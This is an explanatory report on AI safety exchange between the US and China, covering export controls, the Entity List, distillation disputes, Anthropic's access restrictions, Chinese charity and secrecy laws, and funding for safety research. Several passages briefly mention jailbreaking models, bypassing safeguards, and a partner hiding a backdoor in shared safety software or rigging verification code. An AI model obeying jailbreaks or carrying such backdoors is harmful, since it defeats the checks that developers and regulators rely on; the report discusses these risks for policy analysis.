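Amodei's company has far more influence in Chinese labs through its products. Lambert reports that most AI developers in China are obsessed with Claude, although it is nominally banned there. Some of the researchers he met mentioned programming with Chinese tools, such as those for Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM, but all of them mentioned Claude. Surprisingly few mentioned Codex, OpenAI's rival product. The Lingua Sinica writer met technicians who were using Claude Code to build their companies' models. One of them wrote his prompts in English.

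ChatGPT, an American product, also helped lead to DeepSeek's creation. Liang has said in interviews that he decided to hire researchers for large language models only after ChatGPT became popular. No Western safety essay is known to have had a comparable effect.

Using Claude all day makes an engineer familiar with a model that has relatively strong safeguards, but it doesn't make the engineer agree with Anthropic about safety. Claude's behaviour may also spread more directly. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, according to NDTV Profit. If the accusation is true, some of Claude's caution could have been copied along with its skills, though not much can have survived, since Chinese models remain considerably easier to jailbreak.

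Lab staff do consult one kind of Western writer about their work: those who assess new models. A researcher told the spring visitors that Chinese benchmarks were not considered reliable, and so relied on Artificial Analysis, SemiAnalysis and Interconnects to judge new models. Interconnects is Lambert's publication, which may help explain why some technicians were so pleased to meet him.

Of the three claims, only the one about exposure has good support, and mainly for researchers who read English and meet foreigners. The evidence on superintelligence goes against the claim about belief, and although researchers do worry about misbehaving agents, that worry seems to come mostly from working with them. The claim about action rests on one unnamed team's use of METR, which does research rather than writing manifestos. A Western writer who wanted to change what a Chinese lab does might get further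 by adding a safety score to a ranking its engineers already check, since White found that they care a great deal about where their models place.

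## Laws and company rules that restrict contact

American export law mostly exempts published information, so engineers in Beijing can read a safety score on a public ranking without anyone's permission. But sending Z.ai an unpublished copy of the test behind that score might require a licence from the US government, which would probably refuse it. Companies and the Chinese government add their own restrictions.

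### How American export law treats information

The Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical information as well as chips and machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, explains their limits in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. An American researcher has to answer four questions.

1. Is it technology or software? "Technology" here means roughly the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. An argument that AI systems might deceive people is neither, so she can make it to anyone.
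2. Is it public, or on its way to becoming public? The regulations don't apply to anything she posts on an open website or hands out freely at a conference that the interested public can attend. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A draft paper is exempt when she sends it to a foreign co-author, provided she means to publish it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, it doesn't matter whether a journal ever accepts it.
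3. Is she exporting it? Emailing it abroad is an export. So is showing source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Boston College's *Key Definitions* includes oral briefings, demonstrations and site visits. American permanent residents are exempt, as the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* points out.
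4. Does the export need a licence? Often it doesn't. The answer depends on the item, the destination, the purpose and the recipient. Items that are not on the Commerce Department's control list fall into a category called EAR99, and most of these can go to China freely.

The deemed-export rule is meant to stop a foreign government from learning through a visiting engineer what it is not allowed to buy. The rule restricts university safety research very little. A Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley can work on interpretability with American colleagues because they all intend to publish. The rule is a greater burden for a company such as Anthropic, which keeps much of its code secret and has to check whether any of it is controlled before a Chinese engineer sees it.

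### Which Chinese labs are on the Entity List

The answer to the fourth question changes if the recipient is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that it believes have acted, or may act, against American national security or foreign policy. Officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a lab on the list.

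Two of the labs in the Chinese safety debate are on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security added ten Z.ai companies in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) and BAAI in March (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). Both entries require a licence for every item the regulations cover, with a presumption that officials will refuse it. According to the Bureau, this includes EAR99 items, so even ordinary unpublished software needs a licence.

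| Lab | On the Entity List? | What the American government has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes, since January 2025 | Says its AI research advances China's military modernisation |
| BAAI | Yes, since March 2025 | Says it developed large models and chips for defence purposes and sought American items in support of military modernisation |
| DeepSeek | No, as of June 2026 | An interagency committee approved its addition in 2025, but the Commerce Department has not added it |
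| Alibaba | No, as of June 2026 | Put on a separate list of Chinese military companies in June 2026 |

The US has added Alibaba to a government list of Chinese companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). The list mainly affects business with the Defense Department and doesn't require anyone to get a licence before sending Alibaba a safety test.

The security argument for the Entity List is that a lab that builds AI for the Chinese military could put American software to the same use, and the Commerce Department can't easily check what happens to software after it leaves. But the notices explain each lab's listing in only a sentence or two, so outsiders can't judge the evidence. BAAI called its listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it, according to Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global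 AI*. Z.ai told investors and customers not to worry, judging by the headline of Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

The choice of labs on the US entity list is unfortunate for safety exchange. The list includes Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments, and BAAI, which hosted one of the International Dialogues, but not DeepSeek, which has rarely appeared at such meetings. Z.ai's listing and its signature may share a cause. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) attributes the listing partly to Z.ai's closeness to the Chinese government, and a company with those ties may also feel safer signing a foreign pledge.

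DeepSeek's legal status could change quickly. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes DeepSeek as one of more than 100 companies that the Trump administration had put off blacklisting to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. A State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services and tried to obtain American chips through shell companies. By June 2026 the government had added nobody to the blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, complained that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool. An American university starting a joint project with DeepSeek would have to consider that the project might need a licence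 halfway through.

### Sharing a safety test with Z.ai

Suppose a researcher at an American nonprofit has written a test of whether AI agents exceed their permissions, and an engineer at Z.ai in Beijing wants to run it on the company's next model. The test is ordinary software in the EAR99 category, so the researcher could send it to most Chinese companies without a licence. She has several ways to share it with Z.ai.

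| What she does | Export rules | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the test online | Do not apply | Z.ai can download it like anyone else |
| Presents it at an open conference | Do not apply to what she tells everyone | The engineer can attend and ask questions |
| Sends him unpublished code | Probably do not apply if she intends to publish it and he is a co-author or doing fundamental research; otherwise she needs a licence | A private test will probably stay private |
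| Gives him access to a closed model | Depends on what he can see or copy | The developer's own rules will probably stop her first |

The rules treat a researcher's conference talk differently from a conversation over coffee afterwards. If she uses that conversation to explain parts of a test that are unpublished and that she means to keep secret, she may be releasing technology to the listener's employer, because a spoken exchange counts as a release. The conference exemption covers only gatherings open to the interested public. The International Dialogues are closed, so scientists there can't rely on the exemption, but they seldom need it because they mostly discuss policy.

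Unpublished code is the hardest case because safety researchers have good reasons to keep some tests private. Public test questions tend to end up in training data, and a model can then score well by remembering the answers. Questions about making a pathogen might also help someone make one. But when a researcher restricts her results, those results lose the exemption for fundamental research. Export law therefore restricts her least on the tests that least need to be secret, and it can prevent her from sharing a sensitive test with even one trusted colleague at a listed lab. If the test concerned biological weapons, separate rules on what Americans may do to assist weapons programmes could also apply.

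She could not avoid this by sending the code through a friend in London. The regulations still apply to American items abroad, so the friend would need a licence to pass the code on. They would usually not cover a test that the friend wrote in Britain and that contained no American software.

Safety researchers seem to have made very little use of another route. The regulations exempt EAR99 software that people release while developing or applying a technical standard, as long as they intend the standard to be published. The exemption also covers procedures for checking whether a product meets the standard. If the researcher and Z.ai's engineer were both working on a public standard for testing agents, she could probably share her draft code with him for that purpose. Such a project is realistic, since Chinese and American companies have already worked together on the World Digital Technology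 Academy's testing standards.

Ordinary use of a closed model such as Claude probably doesn't count as exporting it, because the user receives only answers, and under the regulations a release usually means that a foreigner gets to see technology or source code. Giving a foreigner a password that would let him copy the software would need the same permission as sending it to him. The status of ordinary use is now uncertain, however, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off ordinary access to two models.

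For a researcher who wants to share a test with Z.ai, the Entity List forbids one kind of exchange and allows several others, but it probably deters some of those too. A university lawyer who sees Z.ai on a government blacklist may well advise the researcher to avoid the company altogether, and the researcher has little to gain by arguing.

### Who may use Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by entities in China and other countries it considers adversarial. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the rule applies wherever the organisation is based and can affect customers who use Claude through another company's cloud. Claude was already unavailable in China, but Chinese companies had been able to buy access through subsidiaries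 in places such as Singapore.

Anthropic argued that the Chinese government can compel companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that those companies could also use Claude to build military applications or train rival models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule might cost Anthropic the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue.

The rule forbids a Chinese-owned company from using Claude to check its own safety tests or compare its safeguards with Anthropic's, but it doesn't stop anyone at Anthropic from talking to a Chinese researcher about safety. Engineers at Chinese labs were still using Claude Code in spring 2026, so safety teams that follow the terms lose access that product teams keep by ignoring them. The announcement of the rule may also have led Yao Shunyu, the physicist, to leave Anthropic that month, since it was probably the statement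 about China he objected to.

The American government went further on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company then blocked everyone, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes. Checking every user's nationality would presumably have been difficult.

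According to press reports, the Commerce Department acted after Amazon and other companies warned that people could bypass the models' safeguards and misuse them. Anthropic defended the safeguards. Around 100 American organisations that run critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos first, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls completely. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked closely with the company to analyse and approve Fable. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. In return, it got its customers back, though The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

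The government was understandably worried about models that can find and exploit software flaws, but nationality was a poor way to decide who was dangerous, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American. For eighteen days, the order kept foreign safety researchers, including any who worked at Anthropic, away from the models they most needed to study. It applied to testers from allied countries such as Britain as well as to those from China. The order no longer forbids anything, but an American lab deciding whether to give a Chinese citizen a central role in safety testing now has to consider that the government might cut off that person's access overnight.

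### The distillation dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic complained about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. OpenAI also warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models. In September, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described industrial-scale distillation campaigns and linked them to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. All six are among the nine leading Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis reviewed. The agencies thought it likely that the Chinese government was aware of the campaigns.

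Chinese officials have objected in general terms to American measures against these companies. Asked about the Entity List in June, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian urged the United States to stop politicising and weaponising technology and trade, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). His objection was to American motives and did not address whether any company used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers.

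American developers have a reasonable security interest in preventing distillation, because a rival can use it to acquire abilities that were expensive to develop and might not acquire the safeguards. No law forbids a lab from discussing safety with a company it has accused of distillation, but the accusation makes such discussions much harder to defend. An Anthropic manager who proposed sharing a new safety technique with Moonshot would have to explain to colleagues why Anthropic should help a company it says defrauded it.

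The dispute also affects safety testing. Safety evaluations, much like distillation, involve sending a model thousands of prompts and saving the answers, often from automated accounts. A developer that gets better at blocking distillation will sometimes block evaluations too, unless testers can identify themselves. Western testers can usually ask the developer for permission, but a Chinese group that wants to include Claude in a comparison, as Concordia AI does, is in a weaker position to ask.

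### DeepSeek on government computers

On 19 October 2026 the US government made public an order requiring its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their computer systems. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had signed it on 24 July, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies must also stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on its models. The order does not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which make their own rules.

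The Department of Homeland Security gave several reasons for the order, including that DeepSeek stores user data in China, where the state can demand it, so a civil servant's questions could reveal government business. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* also quotes the department's warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order covers both DeepSeek's app and website and copies of the open-weight model that agencies run on their own computers. The argument about data is strong for the app and website but much weaker for the local copies, because those prompts need never leave the agency's computers.

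In response to the order, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposes "the over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. Ordinary civil servants probably lose little in practice, since several agencies had already blocked DeepSeek in early 2025. When FedScoop asked that June, the Department of Agriculture knew of only one attempt to open it, according to *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*.

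The order could do more harm to government safety testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to a civilian department, so it would presumably need an exception to run DeepSeek's next model on its own systems. FedScoop had already noted that the need for research exceptions complicated proposals in Congress for a ban. Agencies could apply to CISA for exceptions, but they had to do so within 60 days of the order and explain why they needed the product and how they would reduce the risks. The order therefore makes it harder for government testers to study a Chinese model. It doesn't have this effect on private labs or universities because anyone outside government can still download and run DeepSeek, as TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* points out.

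Amazon offers GLM-5.3 on its cloud even though Z.ai is on the Entity List. The list restricts exports to Z.ai but doesn't stop Americans from using what the company has published, so Amazon can host the open weights without exporting anything to it. Amazon's hosting also makes the model easier for Western safety researchers to test, because they no longer need their own hardware to run it.

### What China restricts

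The best-known Chinese restrictions on lab staff have been described only in press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's parent was holding their passports. Neither report is based on a published rule, so it is hard to tell how many people the restrictions cover or whether they still apply.

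If the reports are right, they may partly explain DeepSeek's absence from international safety meetings, which otherwise looks like a lack of interest. They don't describe a ban on all foreign travel by Chinese AI experts. Andrew Yao went to London for the fifth International Dialogue in April 2026, though he is a professor, not an employee of a company with secrets to protect. White, the Linux Foundation visitor, had no trouble meeting DeepSeek staff in China that month. A Western organiser who wants company engineers at a workshop would probably do better to hold it in Shanghai or Singapore than in San Francisco, although China's law on foreign nonprofits makes it harder for some organisers to work in Shanghai.

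China, like the United States, is concerned that an engineer who knows how a lab trains its models might reveal the methods, willingly or not. Travel restrictions mainly reduce informal contact, since engineers who can't travel can still read what foreign researchers publish.

One of China's public secrecy rules forbids a kind of safety exchange. Since September 2021, regulations on security flaws in network products have prohibited people from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, other than the company that makes the product. Companies must also report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. The rule limits what labs can share about models that can find such flaws, including GLM-5.3. Z.ai could tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but it could not send METR a list of unfixed flaws as evidence of what the model can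 do. There is a real security reason for this, since attackers could use such a list. Many Western security experts dislike the rule because it also gives the Chinese state early knowledge of flaws that its hackers could use.

The revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, is vaguer. It requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if it leaked. This is more likely to affect a state-backed institute such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory than a private company. The law mostly works by deterrence, because someone at such an institute who wanted to show foreigners an unpublished evaluation would have to guess whether it was a work secret, and it would be safer not to share it.

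Blocked websites are a smaller obstacle. Chinese lab researchers get around the block on X every day, though doing so takes some trouble and may carry some risk. The block may limit what they post in reply more than what they read.

### Visas and conferences

American visa rules matter most to people at the start of their careers. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which the armed forces draw on civilian technology. The government does not publish a full list of those institutions, so students may not learn that the rule covers them until their visa interview. Supporters of the rule argue that such people could take sensitive skills home to the military. Those it covers cannot spend months working beside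 safety researchers in Berkeley. Other applicants face uncertainty and delays that can make them miss a three-month fellowship.

US visa policy has also been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August President Trump was saying 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. A Chinese student choosing a doctoral programme between those two announcements could reasonably have picked one in Singapore or stayed in China.

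Open conferences should have fewer legal problems, since export law exempts papers submitted for publication. But NeurIPS caused a serious dispute in March 2026. According to press reports, its new submission instructions barred institutions under American sanctions and linked to a government search tool that also covered the Entity List. If the ban applied to everyone on that list, researchers at Z.ai or BAAI could not have submitted papers. Chinese scientific associations called for a boycott, and one said it would stop paying for researchers to attend.

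Within days, the organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and limited the rule to a much narrower sanctions list, used mainly against terrorists and criminals. Conferences have some reason for caution, because an American organisation can be punished for providing services to someone on that list, but the original rule went well beyond what the law required. Until the organisers corrected it, Chinese researchers had no way to know that the rule was a mistake. Some may have sent their best work elsewhere that spring, including safety papers that Western researchers would otherwise have discussed with them in person.

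## Why China has few independent AI safety organisations

Even a Western nonprofit that complies with export rules may struggle to find a similar Chinese organisation to work with. METR, for example, is funded by donations, is independent of governments and AI labs, and employs people full-time to study dangerous AI. In China, similar work mostly happens in universities and state-backed laboratories. When Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution visited China, he found no groups like those in America where a few eccentric people get one rich donor to fund them for a decade.

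Nick Corvino, who used to live in Beijing, thinks China has few independent AI safety organisations mainly because of a lack of money. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, he writes that he met many talented people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, but hardly anyone could offer them a job. He attributes the lack of money largely to how China regulates charity.

### Charity under supervision

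China's modern charitable sector grew quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, but corruption scandals soon damaged public trust in it. The 2016 Charity Law set out charities' legal status, tax benefits and fundraising rules. In return, charities had to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but not independent groups setting their own political agendas.

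Article 4 of the law now puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. ChinaTalk presents this as part of the 2016 reform, but legislators only added that wording in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The law's political conditions have therefore become more explicit since it was passed.

None of this forbids research on AI safety. But a cautious donor would probably choose a charity that buys computers for rural schools over one that publicly criticises Alibaba's safety testing, because the first obviously fits what the government wants and the second might not.

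### What a foreign donor has to do

Western foundations might have paid for such work instead, but a second law, also from 2016, restricts how overseas nonprofits can operate in China. They have two legal options:

- They can register a representative office, under the supervision of the public security authorities.
- They can file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. The money must then go through the partner's bank account, and the partner has to account for it separately.

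An organisation that does neither can't run activities in China or pay others to run them on its behalf, as EconoTimes explains.

A foundation in London that wanted to pay three young researchers in Beijing to study deceptive models for a year couldn't simply send them the money, as it could if they lived in Berlin. It would probably partner with a university, and the researchers would work on a university project. The law also leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities to separate rules, which gives foreigners another reason to go through a professor.

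Shawn Shieh, a research associate at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits used to get 80 to 90% of their money from abroad, but got 80 to 90% of it from within China in the years after the law. Domestic donations were also growing, so these percentages don't show whether the nonprofits ended up poorer. But AI safety groups would have had trouble replacing foreign donors, because their work appeals mainly to those donors.

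### Where Chinese donations go

Corvino's figures for Chinese donations match *Giving China 2024*, a report by Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data, which EconoTimes cites. His American figures match Giving USA's annual estimates. His billionaire counts come from Forbes.

| | China | United States | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations in 2023 | $21 billion (151 billion yuan) | $557 billion | *Giving China*; Giving USA |
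| Share from companies | 77% | 7% | The same |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% | The same |
| Billionaires | 539, worth $2.2 trillion | 989, worth $8.4 trillion | Forbes |

The American total is about 26 times the Chinese one. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the Chinese total covers only gifts to social organisations and Red Cross bodies, but differences in coverage are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

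Health received 37% of Chinese donations, education 25%, and scientific research just under 10%, or 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion). Nobody has separated out the part that went to AI safety, so Corvino's claim that independent safety groups have almost no money is his own judgement. It is plausible because he knows the field and there are few such groups to fund.

Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. He predicts that this will pass $1 billion by next year, once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public and made their staff richer. As a rough check, the 2025 figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main Western funders, add up to about $566 million, near the top of his range. The funders' expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion. That total counts some money twice and includes some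 work on other causes, but it suggests that his forecast was, if anything, too low. Anthropic has gone public since he wrote, according to Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026).

### A graduate in Beijing and one in London

A graduate in London or San Francisco who wants to work on AI safety can apply for a fellowship such as MATS or a job at a nonprofit such as Apollo Research. If she wants to work on her own, she can apply to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of up to $20,000 and decides in five days on average. It also offers career changers up to $200,000. If she wants to start an organisation, she can apply to Project Tailwind, a programme run by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. Its smallest grants are $200,000 to $2 million. She can spend years on a question that one donor considers important, even if neither her government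 nor any AI company does.

People in Beijing who want to work on AI safety have fewer choices than their Western counterparts. They could take a doctorate with a professor who is interested in safety, though ChinaTalk describes that route as underfunded. Concordia AI was hiring seven people in spring 2026, which is a lot for such a small field. State-backed laboratories have some posts, and ByteDance's new safety department may have more, though White found that company safety jobs were mostly about moderation, compliance and misuse. In all of these positions, their research has to interest a supervisor, a laboratory director or a regulator. People around them will also expect them to get a "real" job eventually, so they may end up studying AI safety in their spare time.

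An AI safety researcher in Beijing could try to move abroad, if he can get a visa. Some Western funders would consider supporting him in Beijing. The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund, for example, has no geographic focus. But any foreign nonprofit would first have to comply with China's law on overseas nonprofits before funding his work there.

Safety researchers in the West have more freedom, but not much job security. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individual researchers, used to give away $5 million to $6 million a year. It gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for almost three-quarters of the 2025 total on Manifund's list, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and other major donors have much of their wealth invested in AI, so a crash in AI companies' share prices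 could also put safety researchers out of work, a risk that a professor at Tsinghua doesn't face.

### Universities, laboratories and committees

In China, universities do most of the safety work that independent groups do in the West. Concordia AI identified 28 key safety research groups in its 2026 report, and 20 of them are at universities. These groups have students, salaries and some computing power, and foreign universities can work with them fairly easily. Most of the rest of the field belongs to the state. CnAISDA might have become a separate employer, but it consists of existing institutions.

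None of the large state-backed bodies works mainly on safety. BAAI also trains models such as Emu3.5, and CAICT does much other work for the industry ministry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and a safety platform called Shu'an, released this year, but it also trains models. A safety researcher at any of these places must compete with colleagues for money and computing time.

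ChinaTalk suggests that China's most consequential AI safety body may be a committee. TC260, which drafts national standards for cybersecurity and AI, set up an AI Safety Working Group in March 2026. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the group, and his four deputies come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police ministry research institute, a state centre that evaluates information security, and CAICT. All five already have jobs elsewhere, so the group gives established people more influence but offers new graduates very few positions.

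Its work is also more practical than Zhou's own interests might suggest. At the first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's priorities for the year include safeguards for agents, but also data protection and chatbots that imitate people.

### Safety as a business

Companies that sell safety services are the main alternative to working for the state. They have customers because anyone launching a public chatbot in China must first submit paperwork to the Cyberspace Administration, including a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms.

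For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, Corvino posed as a student start-up with an adapted Alibaba model and asked sellers on the shopping site Taobao for help with a regulatory filing. They quoted him 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for the full filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and refund him if the regulator rejected them.

RealAI does more serious work, testing how well models resist attacks, monitoring them after launch, and researching interpretability and loss of control. The internet company NetEase also tests models, and Z.ai has said it uses NetEase to check for dangerous capabilities before release. But whoever pays for a private test can usually keep the result private, so these firms are a poor substitute for a nonprofit that publishes its findings.

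The size of this market is uncertain. BotSmart, whose products include tests of "ideological alignment", claims it was worth 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028. It gives the growth rate as 22.3% a year, but those figures imply about 28%. Corvino doubts the forecast because customers buy what the regulator demands. So far the regulator has mostly demanded control of political and social content, and officials have responded little to Chinese models' weak results on severe risks.

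AI agents could increase demand for safety testers in China. A list of blocked terms is little help in checking a system that makes payments or sends messages on its own. If the government starts punishing companies for what their agents do, those companies will need testers who can find out how an agent misbehaves, and RealAI could hire more of the people who now cannot find such work.

### The advantages of being close to the state

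Basing the field in universities and state institutes has some advantages. Professors train new researchers every year, and most of what they learn is published. Someone like Zhou can also take a finding from his laboratory to the committee that writes the standards, whereas METR would have to persuade a government that may not want to regulate. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment saw signs in a speech by Xi Jinping that the experts behind CnAISDA were influencing the leadership.

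Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the government has grown more cautious about new rules and that academic debate seems to have limited effect on policy. It adds that the Cyberspace Administration now works largely through TC260. If so, a seat on one of TC260's working groups gives a researcher more influence over policy than a famous name does.

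Having few independent organisations mainly makes it harder for China to explore ideas that sound strange at first. Corvino recalls that in 2019 much of what safety researchers now study seemed like science fiction, and Western researchers could pursue it because they didn't need official approval. A Chinese doctoral student with an equally odd idea would have to convince a supervisor who has a career to protect. Chinese researchers can make up for part of this by building on published Western work, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did when it built REX on gradient routing, but only while Western researchers keep publishing.

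### Is money really the bottleneck?

Corvino is probably right that the lack of a salary held back most of his Beijing acquaintances. Chinese research on AI safety has grown quickly in universities, where people can get paid for it, so a lack of interest can't fully explain why China has few independent safety organisations.

But much of the shortage he describes is political. The low end of his estimate for Western giving, $250 million a year, is about 0.01% of what Chinese billionaires own, and he points out that one or two of them could pay for a sizable field. None has, which is hard to explain except by their priorities or caution. He also concedes that Beijing would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for AI safety.

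Other explanations put more weight on what people in China worry about. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, says that warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and Western to many Chinese people. It suggests that if an AI system went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, black out the internet and detain those responsible. An official who believes that has little reason to want an independent group watching the labs, and the interns Kevin Xu met, who thought safety was the government's job, would have little reason to start one. Priorities also matter more than money inside the companies, since Alibaba could easily afford to write a safety framework.

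Political limits clearly leave room for AI safety research. Concordia AI publishes its unflattering test results for Chinese models in both Chinese and English, and The Cognitive Revolution found no sign that this had got it into trouble. The state seems much more worried about who organises and funds such research than about the research itself. More foreign money would therefore mostly pay for more university projects, at least under the present law.

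The Western funder Coefficient Giving was looking for grantmakers with a background in China in May 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* Another, the Astralis Foundation, wants to build up AI safety in Asia, including China, and expects to raise about $100 million this year for all its work. The grantees named on Manifund's list include a hub in Singapore but none in mainland China. If Astralis manages to support a small independent group in Beijing, Corvino's explanation will look much stronger.

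## Which safety research the two sides could share, and what governments have agreed

If a small independent group did open in Beijing, it would soon have to decide which projects it could share with a Western partner such as METR. Safety research can help a rival build better models. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the answers they prefer. This makes the model less likely to say harmful things, but also a much better product. Other safety work can reveal weaknesses in a country's computer systems, or require a partner to give access that a rival could abuse.

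In 2025, two groups of researchers at Western institutions tried to find subjects that avoid these problems. One looked for research that would be safe to share, and the other for subjects on which the two countries already agreed. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which supports the International Dialogues, was a lead author in both groups, so neither was likely to oppose dialogue between rivals.

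### Four risks of working with a rival

Academics who work with partners in a rival country usually have to check the partner's identity, military links and place on sanctions lists. These checks have little to do with what the technology can do. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add four risks that depend on the research itself:

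1. The work might make the world's best AI systems more capable.
2. It might improve the rival's systems more than one's own.
3. It might expose secrets about other sensitive technology. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know how the grid's defences work.
4. It might give the partner a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

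The first risk exists even when both sides gain equally, because a country may have preferred to make the discovery alone.

The researchers applied these criteria to four areas and concluded that verification and protocols would be easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim, such as a lab's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. An inspector can confirm the figure without learning how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft fly over them with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector inside a data centre might notice its security systems, and a partner who helped write the checking software could rig it to hide cheating. To address rigging, they propose developing the software in public and paying people who find flaws.

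Protocols are written procedures, such as the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. They mostly record what everyone involved already knows, so writing them together reveals little. The danger is that a government or company will push for rules that suit its own products.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because a computing cluster can train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one. Software for running tests is an exception, and the researchers cite the British institute's Inspect, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses. Evaluations vary most in risk, because a test for bias reveals very little, while a test for hacking ability may reveal a lot.

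These are informed judgements, since nobody has measured what leaked from past projects. The researchers also set out to compare only risks, not benefits, which favours projects that do little. Verification, for example, comes out well partly because it would rarely teach a rival anything, but its methods are also immature, so there is relatively little to share for now. Formal proofs that a system meets its specification don't yet work for language models, and methods for checking the use of computing power are at an early stage.

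### Where the two countries' documents agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and the technical reports that come with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Researchers fluent in both languages read the texts line by line, extracted 430 passages, and tagged each with the risks or policies it discussed.

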